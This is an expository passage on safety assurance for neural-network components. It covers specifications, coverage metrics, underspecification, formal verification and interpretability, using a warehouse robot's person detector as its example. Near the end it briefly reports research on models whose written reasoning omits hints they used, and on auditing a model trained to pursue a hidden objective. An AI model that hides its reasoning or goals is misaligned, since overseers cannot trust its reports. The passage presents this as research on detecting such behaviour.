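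*Neuro-symbolic* systems divide the task so that the constraints don't have to apply to pixels. A network turns the image into explicit statements, such as "person, 1.8 m ahead", and conventional rules act on them. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) proposes putting a planner of this kind between a robot's perception and its movements, to check every plan against safety constraints before the robot carries it out. Engineers could trace and test a rule that keeps the robot 1.35 m from people just as they did the laser scanner's rule.

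However, if the network labels a person as a pallet, the robot can obey every rule and still hit them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this an assurance gap between the physical world, the network and the symbols. It suggests that the network should output its uncertainty and the conditions in which its output is valid, along with the label. The rules could then slow the robot down when the label is uncertain, but they wouldn't catch a mistake the network made with high confidence.

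## Can learned behaviour be traced to a specification?

An engineer can point to the requirement behind every line of the laser scanner's code. Critics of learned software argue that nobody could trace a network's behaviour to requirements in this way, because no full specification of that behaviour exists.

### The argument that learned software has no specification

The IET guide and Adelard give much the same argument that a trained network has no complete specification. If engineers could state the right output for every possible input, they could write those rules as ordinary code and would not need to train a network. Since they did train one, they presumably could not state all the right outputs. Without a complete specification, nobody can list all the ways the network might fail, because a failure is a departure from what the specification requires.

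This argument fails when developers can determine the right output but need a more practical way to compute it. The developers of Collins's altitude adviser, for example, can compare its advice with that of the algorithm it replaces, and they use a network because it needs fewer computing resources.

The robot's detector is a harder case, but it has a specification of a kind. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe how to derive one from the safety of the whole system. Engineers define a set *S* of safe states and work backwards through the controller to find what the perception component has to report:

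$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{perception}(x) \in wp(\text{controller})(S)$$

Here *x* is the system's situation, and *wp*, the "weakest precondition", is the least demanding condition on the controller's input that still guarantees a safe result. The robot's controller brakes when the detector reports a person, and the robot needs 1.35 m plus a margin to stop from full speed. Working backwards from a safe result, we get roughly this requirement: the detector shall report a person whenever one is in the robot's path and within 2 m.

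This requirement covers every situation the robot can meet, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. But it refers to people, while the detector receives pixels, and nobody knows how to define "person" as a rule about brightness values. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* cites evidence that rules can only partly define such categories and that people also need examples of them. It suggests that perception may therefore require learning. It proposes requiring conventional programming wherever a function can be fully specified, and relaxing the demand for a complete specification elsewhere.

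So people can state what the detector should do. They cannot refine that statement, step by step, into instructions.

### Training data as a specification

Labelled images replace the missing steps. Each image specifies one output for one input, and the developers rely on training to extend these examples sensibly to the inputs in between.

The data is a very incomplete specification. A greyscale image of only 100 × 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different forms. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but even grouping the realistic ones by their features leaves many cases to cover. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the floor is wet or the person is carrying something, give 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. Rueß and Burton consider sampling every combination prohibitively expensive in many applications.

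The data can also contradict the written requirement. If labellers mark half of the workers hidden behind pallets as "pallet", the network learns from those labels regardless of the written requirement. A network may not even meet the specification its data provides, because training can end with weights that still give wrong answers for some training images.

Training uses the data to produce the behaviour, so agreement with the same data is not an independent check. Separate test data helps, but traceability still breaks between the requirements for the data and those for the component. Adelard points out that developers can write careful requirements for the data and show that they met them, but will find it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to show that data of this quality is enough to make the component meet its own requirements.

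### Three partial requirements for the detector

Engineers can narrow the gap with *partial specifications*, which rule out some wrong behaviour without defining the right output for every image. Adelard advises stating the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance, since a learned component will fail any requirement written in absolute terms. For the robot's detector, three such requirements might be:

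| Type | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Mirroring an image, or changing its brightness by up to 20%, shall change the detector's answer for at most 1 test image in 10,000 | Whether the answer was right in the first place |
| Forbidden output | The detector shall never report an empty aisle when the laser scanner measures an object within 2 m ahead | Whether the object is a person or a pallet |
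| Range and subgroups | At distances from 1.5 to 4 m, the detector shall report at least 998 in 1,000 people in each of three groups: those in high-visibility jackets, dark overalls and other clothing | Which people it misses, and how well it detects groups that nobody listed |

The requirement that forbids an output can be absolute because conventional code can enforce it by comparing the detector's result with the scanner's. For some other properties, engineers can use a formal proof instead of testing.

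Separate limits for subgroups matter because a detector can meet an overall limit while performing badly on one subgroup. Suppose that 95% of workers wear high-visibility jackets. If the detector misses 1 in 10,000 of them but 1 in 100 of everyone else, it misses about 1 person in 1,700 overall. It would meet an overall limit of 1 in 1,000, even though it misses people without jackets ten times as often as that limit allows.

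*An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives another example of a partial specification: a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall. Developers could use this necessary condition to discard false detections, which would prevent some unnecessary stops. It would not help the robot find a person it had missed, because most pallets are under 2.7 m tall too. Developers would need a sufficient condition for that, which is much harder to write.

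A detector that always outputs "person" would meet all three requirements in the table. It would be safe but useless, because the robot would stop for everything. The team therefore has to limit false alarms, for example by requiring the detector to recognise at least 95 pallets in 100. The detector then has to tell people from pallets, but the requirements still do not determine how it does so.

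Engineers disagree about how well conventional testing works on such requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* counts boundary-value analysis, which tests inputs on either side of a limit, among the techniques that carry over to learned components unchanged. Adelard objects that testers often cannot identify the boundaries. Testers can easily apply the technique to a distance limit by placing someone at 1.9 m and then at 2.1 m, but nobody can produce the image that lies exactly between "person" and "pallet".

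### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers of conventional software also measure how much of the code their tests have run. The laser scanner's rule has two branches, one to stop if the distance is below the limit and one to carry on otherwise. Running both branches tests both behaviours. Since a programmer wrote each branch for a reason, a branch that no test reaches points to a missing test or to code that no requirement calls for.

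The program for a simple network is a short loop that calculates a weighted sum *s* for each neuron and then max(0, *s*). Its only decision is in the max function, which returns *s* if *s* is positive and 0 otherwise. Testing it with *s* = 1 and *s* = −1 runs both branches. One photograph of an empty aisle will normally produce many positive and many negative sums, so the team could reach full branch coverage before showing the network an image of a person. *DeepXplore* (2017) reported that ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in every real network it examined.

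*DeepXplore* instead proposed measuring *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. The same ten inputs never took neuron coverage above 34%, or above 1.5% for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Later researchers proposed finer measures. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another adapts MC/DC, a demanding criterion from aviation software that requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

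A coverage measure is useful for safety only if raising it helps to find faults, and the evidence that it does is poor. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100% while unusual behaviour remains undiscovered. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with fault detection in 210 combinations of model, data, coverage measure and test size, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. One of the measures correlated positively with faults in only 3 of 30 combinations.

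*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) used a different measure, the share of adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool the network) in a test set. In a small experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, sets with higher MC/DC-style coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images, with a correlation of −0.54.

This negative result is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. A test set of only adversarial images finds many failures but omits most ordinary situations. A broad test set should have higher coverage, even if the network passes every test in it.

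A newer measure, Neural Coverage, has worse problems. It scores a test set by how widely the neurons' outputs vary, so adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10 for one neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To avoid this, the measure's designers ignore any test that would reduce the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

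They mention one more promising criterion, Input Domain Coverage, which correlates strongly with fault detection. It uses a second network to extract features from the test images, and counts how many combinations of those features the tests include. This is more like counting encounters by posture, light and clothing than counting branches. Testers probably have to judge how complete their tests are from the inputs, because neither the code nor the neurons have provided a reliable measure.

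### Different models with the same test score

Many different networks can meet the same requirements equally well. A very small detector shows why. Suppose that it receives only two facts about an object: *j* is 1 if it has a high-visibility jacket, and *h* is 1 if it has a human outline. The detector calculates

$$p = w_1 j + w_2 h$$

and the robot stops if *p* is at least 0.5. In the training and test images, every person has both features and no pallet has either. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 therefore gives a perfect score.

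The random starting weights determine which pair training produces. Because *j* and *h* are always equal in the data, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Suppose detector A starts with weights of 0.4 and −0.2 and ends with 0.8 and 0.2, while detector B starts with −0.3 and 0.5 and ends with 0.1 and 0.9. No test on the original images could distinguish the two detectors, because they give the same score on every image. But when a worker takes off the jacket, detector A gives a score of 0.2 and the robot drives on, while detector B gives 0.9 and the robot stops.

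In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this *underspecification*. They trained copies of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed much more on altered ones, such as pixelated photographs. Copies of models for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

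Rudin's argument for interpretable models relies on this variety, but it is a problem for a safety case because the team cannot tell from a good test score which of the many models it has.

Later research has tried to use the disagreement. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to train several versions of a model to agree on the labelled data but differ as much as possible on new, unlabelled data. A few extra labels then show which version to keep. For detectors A and B, one labelled picture of a worker without a jacket would be enough. The method can reveal a requirement that nobody thought to write down, provided the unlabelled images include the relevant case.

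### How fixing one error can cause another

Suppose the team discovers detector A's weakness and adds pictures of workers without jackets to the training data. These workers have *j* = 0 and *h* = 1, so their score is *w*₂, which now has to be 1. The score for workers with jackets, *w*₁ + *w*₂, must still be 1, so *w*₁ has to fall to 0.

The retrained detector gives the right answer for every image in the old and new data, but it now misses a worker crouching behind a pallet with the jacket visible and the outline hidden (*j* = 1, *h* = 0). This worker scored 0.8 before retraining, and the robot stopped, but the score is now 0 and the robot drives on. Repeating all the earlier tests would not reveal the change.

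Both weights contribute to many answers, so the team could not correct one answer without affecting others. The same is true of a large network, with millions of weights instead of two. Changes to conventional code can have side effects too, but an engineer who changes the laser scanner's limit can search for every other place where the program uses that number. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how retraining will affect any but the simplest models.

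Adelard argues this from how networks work and does not measure how often it happens. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) counted "negative flips", images that the old model classified correctly and its replacement got wrong. They found negative flips even when the replacement was more accurate overall. Their training method reduced the number of flips but did not eliminate them. Better overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an update is safe.

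### When the specification itself is wrong

Conventional specifications also fail, which weakens the comparison. The IET guide gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light. This seemingly complete rule doesn't cover a broken light or a police officer waving the vehicle through, so conventional software that follows it exactly would behave wrongly in those cases.

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Mary Shaw (2026) distinguishes between software that meets its specification and software that is fit for its purpose. Fitness for purpose depends on a lot of knowledge that nobody wrote down. Shaw describes a chemical plant that moved its operators into a central control room, which gave less control than expected. On their rounds, the operators had noticed smells and changes in sound that the control room's instruments did not report. Learning from data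 does not solve this problem because, as Shaw points out, unwritten knowledge leaves few traces in the records that developers use for training.

Data can also determine the behaviour of conventional software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that caused failures on 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw's summary of the company's initial analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its code in February and had released only data since then.

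The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious example. Its flight control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software largely did what its specification required. But the specification let MCAS rely on one sensor and act again after the pilots had countered it, and the designers of MCAS assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumptions about the pilots were wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidelines.

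Engineers cannot discover that a requirement is dangerous just by tracing it to code. But the written specification made MCAS much easier to correct, because engineers could identify the faulty requirements and replace them. The revised function compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilot's control column. If a neural network had learned to push the nose down, investigators could still have found the broken sensor, but they would have had no rule to rewrite. The accidents are strong evidence against treating a specified component as safe, but they do little to show that specifications lack value.

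### What would settle the disagreement

Engineers who base the safety claim on conventional components can accept all these criticisms of networks, because their guard has a full specification. The 737 MAX is a harder objection to their approach, because MCAS was also a specified function that acted on a sensor reading. A guard built to a wrong requirement will fail systematically, as MCAS did.

Supporters of learning assurance would use partial requirements and data requirements in place of the missing detailed design, but they have no established way to measure whether they have listed enough conditions and tested enough images. Those who prefer a measured failure rate do not need to trace anything to the weights. However, because of underspecification, their evidence applies only to the exact model they tested, not to another trained in the same way.

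People who want models with a known structure see underspecification as a reason to restrict the possible models before training. In the small detector, they could fix *w*₁ at 0 so that the detector cannot depend on jackets. That would protect the worker without a jacket, but not the one whose jacket is the only visible part. The designer still has to know which features matter, which is itself a form of specification.

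A team could resolve part of this by training twenty detectors from different random starting weights, keeping those that meet every written requirement, and running them on the same recordings while the laser guard controls the robot. At five encounters an hour, one robot would record 10,000 encounters in about twelve weeks. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 would miss about 10 of those encounters, and one that misses 1 in 200 would miss about 50.

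If the detectors' miss rates were similar, the requirements would have captured most of what distinguishes one detector from another. If the rates differed by a factor of five, the requirements would lack something important, and the images on which the detectors disagreed would help the team find it. But similar miss rates would not rule out a weakness shared by all twenty detectors, because they would have learned from the same images.

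## What can be proved or explained about a trained network?

Engineers often call a trained network a black box, because nobody can tell from reading millions of weights how it will behave. Adelard cites the opaque decision-making of current AI as one reason hazard analysis is difficult. Engineers can learn more by testing the network, but a computer can also sometimes prove that every input in a given range leads to an acceptable output, and researchers have methods for explaining what a network's answers depend on.

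### How a small change can reverse a decision

Much of the work on proofs concerns *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an image *x*₀ if no change of size up to *ε* alters its decision:

$$|x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{decision}(x) = \text{decision}(x_0)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is one brightness value in the changed image, so *ε* limits the change to each value separately. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, *ε* = 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps on the usual 0–255 scale, a difference that is hard to see.

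Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers often lack this property. They could make a network misclassify a photograph by altering it so slightly that people noticed no difference. Researchers call such images *adversarial examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: a great many tiny changes add up. Suppose that a detector's score is a weighted sum of *n* brightness values. Moving every value by *ε* in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by

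$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each weight has a size of 0.01 and *ε* is 2/255, changing one value by *ε* lowers the score by only 0.00008, but changing all of them lowers it by 0.24. An image of a person that scored 0.60 now scores 0.36, so a robot with a threshold of 0.5 does not stop.

Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.004, which is 55 times less (the square root of 3,072), because most of the changes cancel out. A team could therefore add random noise to its test images thousands of times without finding the change that defeats the detector. Real networks are not weighted sums, but a network built from max(0, *x*) functions behaves like one in a small region around almost any image.

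Adversarial examples matter for a warehouse robot, even though nobody is likely to attack one pixel by pixel, because a detector that passes a test on one image could fail on another that looks identical. The laser rule, by contrast, treats nearby distances alike. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) lists this instability among the major failure modes of learned models. Proofs can rule it out within a stated range of inputs.

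### A proof by hand

A very small network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, which could be the brightness of two pixels, and its output measures the contrast between them:

$$y = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + \max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

*Interval bounding* calculates the range of each quantity in turn. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) lies between 0 and 1. The other term has the same range. Adding the two ranges puts *y* between 0 and 2, which is correct but too wide to prove anything about 1.5. For *y* to reach 2, *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ would both have to equal 1, which is impossible because one is the negative of the other. Interval bounding can't rule out 2 because it tracks only the range of each term, not how the terms are related.

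The problem can be solved by splitting it into two cases. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the term max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) is 0, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the term max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) is 0, so *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. Every pair of inputs belongs to one of these cases, so *y* ≤ 1 everywhere.

Splitting an input's range also lowers the upper bound. If the range of *x*₁ is split at 0.5, the bound is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the lower half and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the upper half. Splitting the range into quarters lowers the bound to 1.25. This is practical for a handful of inputs but not for thousands of pixels.

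Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Using this line for both terms gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2} + \frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel because the lines preserve how each term depends on them. But the line is too high in the middle. At *z* = 0, it allows values up to 0.5, while max(0, 0) is 0. In a deep network, this slack grows from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove anything without a split.

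Modern verifiers combine these ideas:

1. They search for a counterexample by changing an input repeatedly in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the rule.
2. If they find none, they calculate linear bounds for the neurons and the outputs.
3. If the bounds are tight enough, the proof is complete.
4. If not, they pick a neuron whose input could be either positive or negative, treat the two possibilities as separate cases, and return to step 2 for each.

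Every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so a verifier may run out of time without an answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 of these tools performed in July 2026. The results suggest how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (46%). The winner, α,β-CROWN, which also splits, settled 3,164 (94%). Some of the difference comes from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

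### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known proofs about networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The conventional version looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, to approximate the table. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

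Guy Katz and his colleagues at Stanford University checked these networks against ten properties in 2017, using a verifier called Reluplex. One property is that a network must not advise an aircraft that it is "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards it. Some of the checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

The competition still uses these networks. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within the 116-second limit per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many. The tools proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. SuperSimple's quick search found counterexamples in only 38 of those 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which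 a network breaks a rule, so engineers can examine it and decide whether it is dangerous.

Many of the other networks in the competition are much larger, though some are smaller. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six sets of problems:

| Network | Parameters | What each property covers | Average time limit | Settled | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Stability over a band of flight states | 27 s | 80 of 80 | 68 |
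| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, direction and speed | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera movements of around 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 209 s | 99 of 100 | 93 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes to every pixel of one photograph | 480 s | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Changes to every pixel of one photograph | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 127 |
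| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | Changes to one, several or all pixels of one photograph | 20 min | 18 of 18 | 18 |

Verification tools can now prove some properties of networks with over 100 million parameters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that proofs become intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, which is out of date as a statement about size alone. But what the tools prove becomes less useful as the networks grow. For the quadrotor, a proof covers the controller's behaviour over a range of flight states. For indoor object recognition, it covers camera movements of about 0.01 mm, which the warehouse robot travels in 7 microseconds.

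The overall 94% is also not the chance that a tool will settle an engineer's own problem, because some benchmarks exclude the easy cases and 1,080 of the 3,373 problems concern small networks that classify sentences.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, classified 84% of the test photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66%. For another, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. A person detector with 57% accuracy would be useless in a warehouse, even if its robustness could be proved.

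### Networks close to certified use

Aviation has the examples closest to certified use, though they are still demonstrations. Three networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate how much longer an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, will last. Airlines could use the estimates to plan maintenance. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Others require that small errors in the readings not change the estimate much. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

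In a project called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins studied how such proofs could fit into certification. According to EASA, the project identified some methods as efficient ways to meet the objectives of EASA's machine-learning guidance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* adds that the tools still need to handle larger models.

Another candidate is a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial given at Airbus, deals with *hypersafety* properties, which compare a network's outputs for two or more inputs. One example is monotonicity, such as a stopping distance that never falls as speed rises. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to every one.

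### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that the network has the property being proved. Katz's rule about an aircraft straight ahead applies only when that aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, so proving it guarantees nothing about an aircraft 1,900 feet away. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that nobody has used these methods to prove that the networks agree with the whole ACAS Xu table. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in an encounter that none of them covers.

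The robot's detector is harder to verify. Proving local robustness at 10,000 test images covers only small changes to those images, and the image of the next worker will differ from all of them by more than that. A verifier also needs the requirement written as a condition on pixels, and no one can write "report every person within 2 m" that way.

One way round this is to put a second network in front of the detector. This *generator* produces an image from a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle and the conditions around it. A verifier can then treat the two networks as one and check the answer over a range of distances. The competition included 21 problems of this type, in which a network estimates the distance of a vehicle in a generated image. α,β-CROWN proved eight and found counterexamples for 12. For the robot, such a proof could cover every distance from 1 to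 2 m, but only for people the generator can draw, which would exclude someone lying on the floor if it had never learned to draw people in that position.

The program on the robot also differs slightly from the formula in the proof. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add a network's products in a different order from the verifier. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to find adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had classified as robust.

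Rounding is a problem even for the competition's organisers. Since 2026, they have run every claimed counterexample through a fixed version of the same software, and they give a tool the benefit of the doubt if the output misses the limit by no more than 10⁻⁴. They admit a borderline case may still give a different result on another computer. Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than the worst error. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can include rounding in the proof.

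Verifiers also have faults. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. A false proof can go unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and penalise a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers, a type of image network, and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks or it may have a bug, and the competition results don't show which.

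Developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems without a penalty, but an assessor would still want a better reason to trust it than its score. In the long term, the organisers aim to make the tools write out their proofs so that a much simpler program can check each step. The safety case could then rely on the checker, which people can specify and analyse, instead of the verifier.

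Engineers can use methods from conventional software for the step from formula to machine code. Critical Software, a Portuguese company, reports a proof that its low-level code for a network's basic operations matches their mathematical definitions. A compiler can also be proved to preserve the behaviour of the source code. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reports that one such compiler, CompCert, qualified in early 2026 for use on a computer in ATR 42 and 72 airliners.

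### Saliency maps

Explanation methods are meant to show what produced a network's answer. A *saliency map* marks the pixels that most influenced one decision. The basic version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, then shows the largest effects as bright spots.

Detector A, the two-feature detector described earlier, is easy to explain. Its score is *p* = 0.8*j* + 0.2*h*, so the jacket has four times as much influence as the human outline. No test on the original images could reveal this weakness.

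Explanations of real networks can expose similar faults. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, which has a cone-shaped pylon under its rotor. Once engineers know this, they can add other helicopters to the training data and cones to the tests.

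It is much riskier to conclude from a reasonable-looking map that a network has no such fault. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the later layers became random. They still outlined the object in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would. Plain gradient maps and the basic Grad-CAM method passed the test.

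Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a test closer to what a safety engineer needs. They trained networks to rely on irrelevant signals and checked whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tried did not reliably reveal it, and performed worst when the signal was hard for people to see, such as a blurred background. In the warehouse, an engineer who already suspects that the detector relies on the jackets might confirm it from the maps, but one without that suspicion could easily look at the same maps and approve the detector.

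### Mechanistic interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* is a more ambitious attempt to work out the steps of the calculation inside the network, roughly as a programmer would reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how an image classifier recognises cars. One neuron responds to windows above wheels by combining the outputs of earlier neurons that respond to each. But in the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Because a single neuron can have several unrelated roles, researchers cannot simply label each part of a network.

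Researchers now often use an additional network to separate these mixed signals into *features* that each have one meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied such a method to a commercial language model. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active before it answered Austin. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. However, the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing.

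Other results are mixed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to use such features to detect harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. A *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal signals, did better, and the team made research on the features a lower priority. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, found that existing probe designs worked poorly when inputs were much longer than those in training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. They could then isolate small, complete mechanisms for simple tasks, such as ending quoted text with the matching quotation mark, but they have not managed to extend this to large models.

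Engineers can use a language model's written reasoning to help find problems, but not to show that there are none, because the reasoning may leave out information the model used. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

The main weakness of all this work for a safety case is that it is incomplete. Knowing how the robot's detector recognises most people does not help with the worker it misses, because that worker's image may involve a part of the network that nobody has explained. Proofs could in principle remove this weakness. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied very small networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, and used their understanding of them to prove lower limits on the networks' accuracy. The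 better they understood a network, the shorter the proof could be. But the small parts they could not explain added up, and this problem would be worse in a larger network.

### Claims that a safety case can make today

Engineers can analyse a learned component if it is a small network with meaningful inputs. Suppose the robot's team trains a network to predict the stopping distance from speed, load and brake wear. A verifier may well be able to prove that the prediction is long enough for every combination in the operating domain. With a margin for rounding and an independent check of the proof, a safety case could rely on the network in much the same way as it relies on the laser rule. Engineers who want the safety claim to rest on conventional components would have little reason to reject such a network, because they object to software that nobody can analyse.

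For the camera detector, a proof can support a much smaller claim, for example that sensor noise up to a stated level will not change the answer on any of 10,000 recorded images. Such a proof suits learning assurance, where developers have to show that a model is stable, but it does not establish the miss rate. In the formula for the failure probability, a proof of correct behaviour sets *F*(*x*) to 0 throughout a region, and the team still has to measure the failures everywhere else. That region can be the whole operating domain for the stopping-distance network, but for the detector it contains almost none of the images the robot will encounter.

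People who prefer measured failure rates can therefore accept proofs and still insist on testing the detector. *Bounding the Black Box* adds the practical objection that the verifier needs the weights, which suppliers of commercial models often keep secret. Supporters of models with a known structure can point to the 50 failed monotonicity properties, since a network with only non-negative weights would have been monotonic from the start.

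Explanations can support claims about how the team looked for faults. They help to identify hazards, choose new tests and investigate accidents. *Formal and Practical Elements* similarly says that methods for looking inside a network may be useful in development or after an accident but fall short of what certifiers expect of traditional software. No current explanation method can support the claim that a detector has no dangerous dependence on jackets or anything else.

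Experiments with planted faults could show whether this is too pessimistic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, partly by using interpretability tools, while the team without this access failed. A similar trial for the warehouse could use hundreds of detectors, some with a planted weakness, such as missing anyone who stands on a yellow floor marking. If investigators who had only the weights found all of 300 planted weaknesses, without raising many false alarms, we could be 95% confident that the investigators miss fewer than 1 in 100 weaknesses of that kind. They would also have to find weaknesses that arose by accident in training, because planted ones may be easier to spot.

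## Does the algorithm respond to causes or only to correlations?

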